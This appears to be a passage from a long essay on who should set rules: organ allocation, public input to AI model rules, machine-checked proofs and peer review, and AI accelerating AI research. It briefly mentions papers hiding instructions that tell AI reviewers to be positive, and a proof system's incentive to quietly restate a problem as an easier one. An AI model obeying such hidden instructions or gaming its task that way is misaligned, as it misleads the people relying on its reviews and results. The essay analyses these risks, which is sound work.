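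American administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do, contains a version of this idea. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, Congress must clearly authorise major policy choices. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a trap in which governments need expert agencies for complicated problems, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to understand and control it. Caputo argues that people can't meaningfully review or contest a decision unless they can understand it. The lung score meets that standard fairly well, since anyone can look up the weights and formulas, although few people could calculate what the new distance curve does.

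One objection is that expert bodies already set weights like these, often with much less public involvement. For about two decades, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally recommended treatments that cost the health service no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, and Parliament never voted on that range. Breast screening programmes set recall targets in a similar way. Requiring more process also delays changes. Caputo describes an American air pollution standard for which changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Soon after the lung score began, patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, received fewer transplants than the simulations had predicted. The network raised their points within about six months. If the change had required an act of Congress, some of those patients would probably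 have died before it passed.

The reply shows that legislators shouldn't set every weight, but experts may still need permission to set them, because a common practice can lack authority. The network has some permission, since Congress set it up and federal rules specify what its policies must achieve and require it to review them. However, the network's members elect its board, so voters at large can't remove board members, and only HRSA answers to an elected president.

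A sensible division of work would have elected officials set the goals and limits, and an expert body propose weights within them. That body would publish worked examples of who gains and who loses, and hear objections before the weights take effect. Software could produce the examples, and a system that predicts what people would say might reduce the cost of consulting them. But public opinion shouldn't settle everything, because patients with rare antibodies are too few to win a vote. They need rules that protect them even when most people would rather give the points to someone else.

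The board's 2025 decision followed its legal procedure for emergencies but reversed this order by letting the people affected object only after the vote. It includes one safeguard that other bodies could copy. The new weights expire in May 2027, 12 months after taking effect, unless the board adopts or replaces them after considering public comments. By then the board should know how many distant patients died waiting.

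## Public input to the rules of AI models

Like the organ network, a company that runs a chatbot has to choose rules for many people who disagree with one another. Users can adjust some of the chatbot's behaviour, but everyone gets the same defaults and limits.

### Who writes the rules

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, but that training doesn't determine how it should treat its users. If someone asks whether astronauts landed on the moon, the model could explain the evidence, decline to comment or invent a conspiracy. Developers therefore train it further to prefer some responses to others. Without written rules, those preferences come from whoever rates the responses, and outsiders can't tell which behaviour the developer intended.

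OpenAI published a first draft of its rules, the Model Spec, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explains that the company wanted people to be able to discuss its choices, and that it based the draft on its own documents, research and experience. The 2023 version of Anthropic's rules, which it calls a constitution, borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice and other organisations' principles, but a small group of developers decided what went in.

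Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles to shape a chatbot's behaviour. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, then picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training on many thousands of these choices teaches the chatbot to produce the kind of response the model picked. Changing the principles changes the chatbot's behaviour, so in theory the public could shape that behaviour by writing the principles.

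### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic tried using public input to write rules for an AI model, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 example statements to start with, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding one.

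Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Multiplying the groups' support rates makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. If group A contains 80% of the participants and group B the rest, a statement with 95% support in group A and 50% in group B has 86% support overall but scores only 0.48. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If wheelchair users were 2% of each group and all of them opposed a statement, they could lower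 its support in either group by at most two percentage points.

To make training more likely to work, the researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and maths. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the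 other model refused to answer. These differences fit the two constitutions, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its own.

The participants chose goals but didn't decide how to weigh them against each other. Under their constitution, the model should give the friendliest response and also the most objective one, but these conflict when a user asks about a hopeless business plan. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model. The organ network, by contrast, had to publish a weight for each factor.

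Anthropic kept the final say over what its products would do. It later added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI asks people to rank responses

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, to judge responses to prompts on sensitive subjects rather than write rules. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses according to its reading of the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

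OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one approach, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes herself. She noticed that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicide, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read everyone's reasons if there were a million participants.

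OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One of their reasons, a good one, was that participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a chatbot writing one persuasive political message may not have considered what happens when it writes a hundred million, each tailored to its reader. But the company itself decided whether that reason was good enough, and it didn't show participants the final wording.

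OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. This overstates the role of the 1,000 people consulted, because the company may decline their advice. They did supply information that changed the rules. The next question is whether a company needs people even to supply such information.

### An AI that drafts what a group can agree on

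AI may be better than people at finding out what people want. The best evidence comes from a system that Google DeepMind built and named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

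1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. The AI drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and runs a simulated election to choose the best few.
3. The members rank those statements themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
4. The AI revises the statement, and the members vote again.

In 75 of the groups, one extra participant acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The group preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and neither they nor the AI could revise their statements in this comparison. Participants tended to prefer longer statements, and the AI's were longer, but participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

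At the end of each discussion, participants chose whether the AI's final group statement or their own original opinion better expressed what they now thought. They chose the group statement two-thirds of the time. They had spent only five minutes writing their opinions, but many people would struggle to state their own values as well as the AI did after reading a paragraph from them.

On average, the statements reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. Tessler and colleagues measured how close each statement was to the two sides' opinions. Minorities averaged 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 after the criticisms. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

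None of this shows that a company could leave people out. The Habermas Machine started from what people wrote and used its predictions only to choose which statements to show them. They then voted, and their criticisms improved the result. In a separate test, groups preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms over revisions by an AI that hadn't seen those criticisms.

### Simulating a thousand people

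A simulation could in principle skip those later steps. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also took a long survey on politics, religion, family and other subjects. The researchers then gave a language model what one person had said and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

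| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's demographic group was barely more useful for predicting their answers than guessing the most common answer. Given the person's interview and other answers, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the person's own consistency in answering.

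A model could one day do better than the last row, because people don't always give their usual answer, as the kidney experiments showed. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so it would be a better guide to her settled view than asking her once.

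Nobody has built a model that good, and Park and colleagues found weak spots in theirs. In games where participants could win real money by cooperating or keeping money for themselves, the simulations predicted individual choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Perhaps people's accounts of their values don't reliably predict what they do when they have something to lose. Five of the researchers have founded or own part of companies that simulate people with AI, although they designed the study before those companies existed.

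The simulations also made people look too similar. Simulated answers varied 87% as much as the real ones, or 70% as much when the model was given only demographic facts. High accuracy can hide this problem. If 100 people in 1,000 oppose a rule, a model that predicts everyone will support it is right 90% of the time but misses all of the opposition.

### Minority views and new questions

Other researchers' tests show that AI stand-ins for the public do worst where a company would most need them. In the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) reported that AI versions of survey participants estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. The AI versions also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin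 (2026) compared 18 models with a large policy survey. The models did much worse on unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, and changing the order of the prompt moved some results by double digits.

Simulated respondents are also less accurate on new questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS, which came within about two percentage points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, ten times as many people would cut the random error by about two-thirds, so nearly all of the simulation's error must have come from the model itself. Verasight sells surveys of real people,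 so, unlike the simulation companies, it has a commercial interest in finding simulations inaccurate.

THESEUS made every party's supporters look more evenly split than they are, whereas the simulated people in Pew's test exaggerated the differences between groups. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to all such systems, and would need to compare each system's answers with real people's before correcting it.

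Rules for AI raise many new questions. In 2023, Huang and colleagues removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to do that. An AI agent with access to email can, so a developer now has to decide whether it should report its own user. Old polls would do little to help a model predict what people think about this, and most people have probably never thought about it.

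### Why a correct prediction isn't consent

Better models may fix these faults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated polls of 14 races missed the winning margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls, and that gap could close. But even if a model had predicted every vote correctly, the states would still have needed to hold the elections, because the votes people cast decide who wins these seats.

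The Pew Research Center takes a similar view of its own work. It accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that "a core philosophical point of polling is that we ask real people". This is less convincing for polls than for elections, because people who answer a poll provide information but don't agree to anything. The 1,002 Americans who used Polis couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else who would talk to the model, and OpenAI's participants couldn't consent to wording they never saw. If a company treats public input as information and keeps the decision for itself, a model that supplied better information could replace the participants with little effect on anyone's rights. The argument from consent therefore doesn't justify these exercises as they stand, but it does support giving people a real decision.

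Someone might reply that people already accept decisions they didn't make. Legislators vote on thousands of questions without asking their constituents, and a wife may decide on treatment for her unconscious husband. She is supposed to choose what he would have chosen, and a model trained on his emails might predict that better than she does.

This reply is right that consent doesn't require a fresh answer to every question. But the legislator and the wife don't get their authority from predicting well. Voters elected the legislator and can remove her. The husband may have named his wife as his proxy, or the law may have done so because he can't speak for himself, and a court can overrule her if she abuses the role. A chatbot's users can speak for themselves, and they haven't appointed anyone to do it for them. Being able to stop using the product gives them some protection, but it doesn't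 protect a voter who receives political messages that someone else's chatbot wrote.

People could appoint an AI to vote on a model's rules for them. A woman with no time to read 95 principles might authorise a simulation of herself to vote on them, check a few of its votes and dismiss it if she disliked them. The simulation would then vote with her authority, much as a legislator does. But a company shouldn't run the simulations that approve its own rules, for the same reason that a party to a lawsuit shouldn't pick the judge. A million simulations built on one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas elected representatives make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

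### Views that people form by talking

A prediction can also match what someone thinks today but not what she would think after discussing the issue. Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly for 200 people representative of the British population. Before the discussions, 39% agreed that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter. After about 15 minutes of discussion per question, 51% did. Even a perfect forecast of people's first answers would have missed that majority.

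Showing people one another's opinions without a mediator didn't bring groups closer together. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, not replace them. But participants in these experiments wrote to an AI in private and never spoke to one another, and their views still converged. This suggests that people can change their minds without meeting in person, though they may gain other things from it.

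A better model might predict what people would think after a discussion, but someone would have to specify which discussion. The British assembly heard no experts. If economists or refugees had spoken to it, support might have ended up at 45% or 60%, and a model can't determine which figure is the public's considered view until someone decides who should have spoken. When every reasonable version of the discussion leads to the same answer, this choice doesn't matter and the prediction may be good enough.

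Predicting people's views may be good enough fairly often. In the main experiments, participants reported no change in their view after 60% of the discussions. Most of the statements in the Polis exercise also drew broad agreement from both groups. Developers could use predictions to find the rules that nobody disputes and save people's time for the disputed ones.

### How many people it takes to check a prediction

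Even a developer that wanted only information would have to ask people, because it has no other way to find out whether its predictions of their answers are right. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* makes this case for surveys in general. NORC is a survey institute and has an interest in that conclusion. But the large errors on new questions support it, because they show that a model's past accuracy is not a reliable guide to how it will do on questions it hasn't seen.

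The developer can check predictions by surveying a random sample of people. A sample of 400 gives a result within about five percentage points, which is enough to expose an error of 12.8 points. A good system could also flag uncertain predictions and survey more people in those cases. As predictions improved, the developer could check fewer of them, just as Utah planned to review fewer of Doctronic's renewals.

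Small groups take more effort to check. A sample of 400 adults would include about four people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and a sample of 1,000 would include about ten. With ten people, the margin of error is about 31 points, so the check would miss almost any mistake the model made about them. The developer would have to deliberately recruit several hundred members of that group. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and at that rate 400 people would cost $24,000.

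## Refereeing research that machines can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof without asking anyone, unlike a predicted opinion, which a developer can check only by asking the person who holds it. Computers can therefore take over much of the work of a referee, the expert who advises a journal or conference on whether a paper is correct, new and important enough to publish.

### What the computer checks

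Mathematicians rely on one another's theorems all the time, and no researcher can personally verify every result, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". They trust the author and the referee instead. Lean, a program introduced in 2013, replaces much of that trust with a mechanical check:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning.
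2. A person or an AI writes the proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

A proof that passes the check is as trustworthy from an unreliable AI as from a careful professor, because the check is the same whoever wrote it. The kernel, the program that does the checking, can have bugs, and Lean's kernel has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. But a kernel is short enough that other programmers can write a second checker independently and run the same proof through both.

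Human referees do miss gaps, even in famous work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and its proof took about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of code. During this work, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification depends on, and had to prove that theorem another way (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

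Someone still has to run the check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician behind the blog explains that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running the check requires hardware and independence from the author, but no mathematical judgment.

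### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is the one its author had in mind.

Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13. One way to put it is that for every number N, however large, there is a number p such that:

p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime

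Suppose a hurried author writes this condition instead:

if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime

The proof is now one line long, because we can choose p to be N itself. N is not greater than N, so the "if" part is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with primes.

Xena gives an example that goes wrong in the other direction. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false as written. An AI told to settle it could return a valid disproof of the version that allows zero, which nobody believed.

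An expert can usually spot such slips by reading a couple of lines. This is harder when the statement uses concepts that Lean's main library doesn't yet define. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when Xena discussed the statement in November, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

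He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake. But if a mistaken definition had added something that doesn't belong, the theorem would still be true, only weaker, and the proof would still pass. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out, though that is far fewer than 43.1 million.

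### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Refereeing the manuscripts by hand would take far longer than producing them did. At 20 hours each, one referee would need about eight years.

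OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have caught the wrong sign. Within four days, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. But it is unusual for one source to release hundreds of papers at once, and because some of them depend on others, one error can invalidate several.

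About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code didn't always verify the main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who had heard only that the paper was "checked in Lean" would wrongly believe that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture.

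Xena has no reason to think the other statements are wrong. The trouble is that for many of the papers nobody has systematically looked.

### The committee that read the definitions

A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed one of OpenAI's results, a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The company announced the proof in late October. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces such theories to work by Yang and Mills in 1954. Physicists use one of them to describe the strong nuclear force, but had never shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

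Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They didn't spend their time looking for gaps. On 25 November they wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

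The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was, on its own, slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Suppose, as a simpler example, that someone announces she has found a prime number above a million, but formally states only that she has found an odd number above a million. The number 1,000,001 satisfies that statement but isn't prime, since it equals 101 × 9,901. Finding out whether her number is prime would take a stricter test. Douglas and colleagues wrote their own stricter tests for OpenAI's construction, and it passed them.

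They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A proof assistant's kernel would not have detected this, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid.

The committee drew a lot of criticism for keeping the proof to itself while it worked. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets the public see a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it". They want physicists to discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then they will release whatever they receive, marked as unassessed, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material that day. The five probably understood the proof better than almost all their critics, but they accepted that this didn't entitle them to decide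 when others could see it.

### Conference rules for authors who may not understand their papers

An author may be unable to explain their own theorem, even if it is correct, important and properly credited. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has rewritten its rules for 2027 largely for this reason. STOC explains that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that makes progress on an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studied it.

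The number of papers is one worry. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more if it did nothing. STOC's public list shows 1,665. If every paper needs three reports, the programme committee's 99 members each have to write or arrange about 50, compared with 24 before.

Each person may now be an author on at most five submissions. Reviewers can see authors' names, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. STOC requires every listed author to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. The organisers post all submissions publicly, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put a paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it, but people remain responsible for the reviews and decisions.

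STOC's most unusual rule concerns understanding and requires every paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Watching all 1,665 videos would take around 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

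That gives a talk a lot of influence over whether a paper is accepted. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the work, but worries about authors who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. He also thinks the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser writes many papers. A talk can also be fluent but shallow. Ten minutes of live questions would test understanding better and be harder to fake, and the committee could save time by using them only for doubtful cases.

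None of this stops, or should stop, someone from asking an AI for a proof and then spending a month learning it. STOC exists partly so that researchers can meet and hear about new work, and a speaker who learned the proof from an AI can answer the audience's questions as well as one who found it.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, has more submissions to handle. STOC puts them at 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. ICLR's submission policies limit each person to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The second limit is easy to enforce, but it most restricts newcomers, whose work the conference has the least other information about.

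### Reviewing papers that no kernel can check

Most research doesn't consist of proofs. Referees can't use a proof kernel to check whether a laboratory contaminated its samples or a survey included a leading question. They have to use judgment, and so does an AI that replaces or assists them.

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the best-designed trial, which randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 for feedback from an AI. The AI privately alerted reviewers to vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, but 27% revised their reviews, making them 80 words longer on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers also became longer. The feedback had no clear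 effect on how many papers were accepted, so it seems to have improved what authors learned from the process more than it changed the verdicts.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and had an AI write reviews. Biswas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI's reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. The AI gave no scores, and people decided what to accept. An author's preference doesn't prove that a review was right, but authors know their own papers well enough to notice when a reviewer has misread them.

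*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was roughly a tenth as likely as human reviewers to comment on a paper's novelty. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well be better at judging what is new.

STOC tried something more modest for its 2026 meeting, offering authors private AI feedback before they submitted. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff names four organisers, three of them from Google. STOC promised that the system would not store the papers or train on them. In a Google Research post from December 2025, the organisers reported that 97% of the participants they surveyed found the feedback helpful. One group learned that a simple mistake they had overlooked for months made their whole proof wrong. The participants volunteered, so they aren't a random sample,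 but finding that mistake before a referee had to was plainly useful.

These trials can't easily show whether an AI would make better decisions than people, because there is no agreed right answer to compare with. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. Each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. An AI could be more consistent than that without being any better at recognising good research, since a system that always favoured long papers would be consistent too. An AI reviewer would also give authors something to exploit. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers containing hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

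### Which of these jobs could pass to machines

Much of the judgment needed to compare a formal statement with its author's intention is technical, even though the comparison looks like a human job now. An AI could try small cases and would notice within a second that Fermat's equation holds when every number is zero. It could also translate the Lean code back into English without having seen the paper, and a second AI could compare the translation with the paper. Two systems could each write a formal version of the same claim, and if someone can prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent, the kernel can check that proof too. Journals could measure how good such systems are by planting misstatements like the one about twin primes.

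But letting one system do everything would be unwise. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and then proves it. A system trained to succeed at proofs has an incentive to translate the problem into an easier one. Giving the translation to a separate system, run by somebody else, would reduce that risk without involving a human referee. Two systems can still misread a question in the same way, and then only the people who asked it can say what they meant, which may take them a minute instead of a month.

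Tracing credit should also become easier to automate, since it starts with searching the literature, and an AI can read far more of it than any committee. That hasn't happened so far. In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The company answered that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* has since promised better citations in future releases. Better records would help too, because the October release included prompts for only ten of the proofs, which leaves outsiders little evidence of what the model was given. A search can't settle how large a contribution from earlier work must be to earn more than a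 footnote, because that is a convention among researchers, which they can change.

Judging a theorem's importance partly means predicting whether other mathematicians will use it, and an AI might predict that better than a tired referee with 50 papers to get through. AI systems already rank open problems in mathematics by importance, and Leech and colleagues mention that the October results include apparent proofs of 90 of the top 500. But a field can also decide to care about a question that leads nowhere useful, just because its members want to know the answer. When STOC chooses which papers get a talk, it directs its members' attention, and it would be odd to give them no say in what they find interesting.

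Understanding is different, because a machine can't do it for someone else. If nobody understands a proof, the theorem is still true, and an engineer who needs only the algorithm loses nothing. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true has to understand the proof herself. AI can help by teaching her, and may explain the proof better than the average paper does.

The more of a paper others can check, the less it needs a named person who answers for it. It matters little whether the author of a Lean proof is honest, because anyone with a big enough computer can recheck the proof. But nobody can repeat a past laboratory experiment exactly as it happened, so readers who have to take the data on trust have good reason to want an author with a reputation to lose.

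## AI developers whose models do the research

Some of an AI company's research is easy to check, since anyone with the right hardware can run a program and see whether it got faster. For the rest, people have to trust whoever did the work, and at the leading companies that is increasingly an AI. A mistake can also spread if a model writes the code that trains its successor, because the successor may inherit the mistake and then help build the next model.

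### How much of the work models do

In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Their research output hasn't grown eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

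METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

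AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim omits the qualifier "on well-specified tasks", which matters because people may still be better at deciding what the task should be.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to double in speed, researchers' own work must have sped up by more than a factor of two. A model's abilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy improvements run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's staff informally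 put the speedup at about 12 times. Cotra works for METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unpublished evidence, and her estimate depends heavily on how much experiments limit research.

### What an engineer's approval adds

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. Approval could mean that an engineer read every line or only glanced at the test results. Reading every line gets harder as the volume of code grows. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 40 to read eight times as much.

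A developer can check some work that she couldn't have written. Suppose an AI rewrites a training program to run 30% faster. She can time both versions and compare the models they produce. But these checks won't show whether the new version makes models behave differently in situations nobody tested. To find that out, someone has to understand the change, and she may not be able to.

Human reviewers used to catch many problems that tests missed. In 2025, METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result shows only that code can pass tests without being good enough to use. An AI reviewer might now catch many of the same problems.

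An engineer may also know better than the AI what the code is for. People at Anthropic still supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic reports large gaps in its ability to choose goals. This is a good reason for engineers to spend their time deciding what to build rather than reading code, but it is an instrumental reason that will disappear if Claude becomes better than people at choosing goals too.

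Approval can also serve as the company's permission for a change to take effect, and the person giving it doesn't have to be the best programmer. A manager can reasonably authorise a release because independent tests went well, just as a hospital's directors can buy a scanner without learning to read scans. The company is then responsible for whether the tests were good enough. The engineer who clicked "approve" becomes another moral crumple zone if the company instead blames her for a flaw she had no realistic chance of finding.

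### Helping a weaker judge

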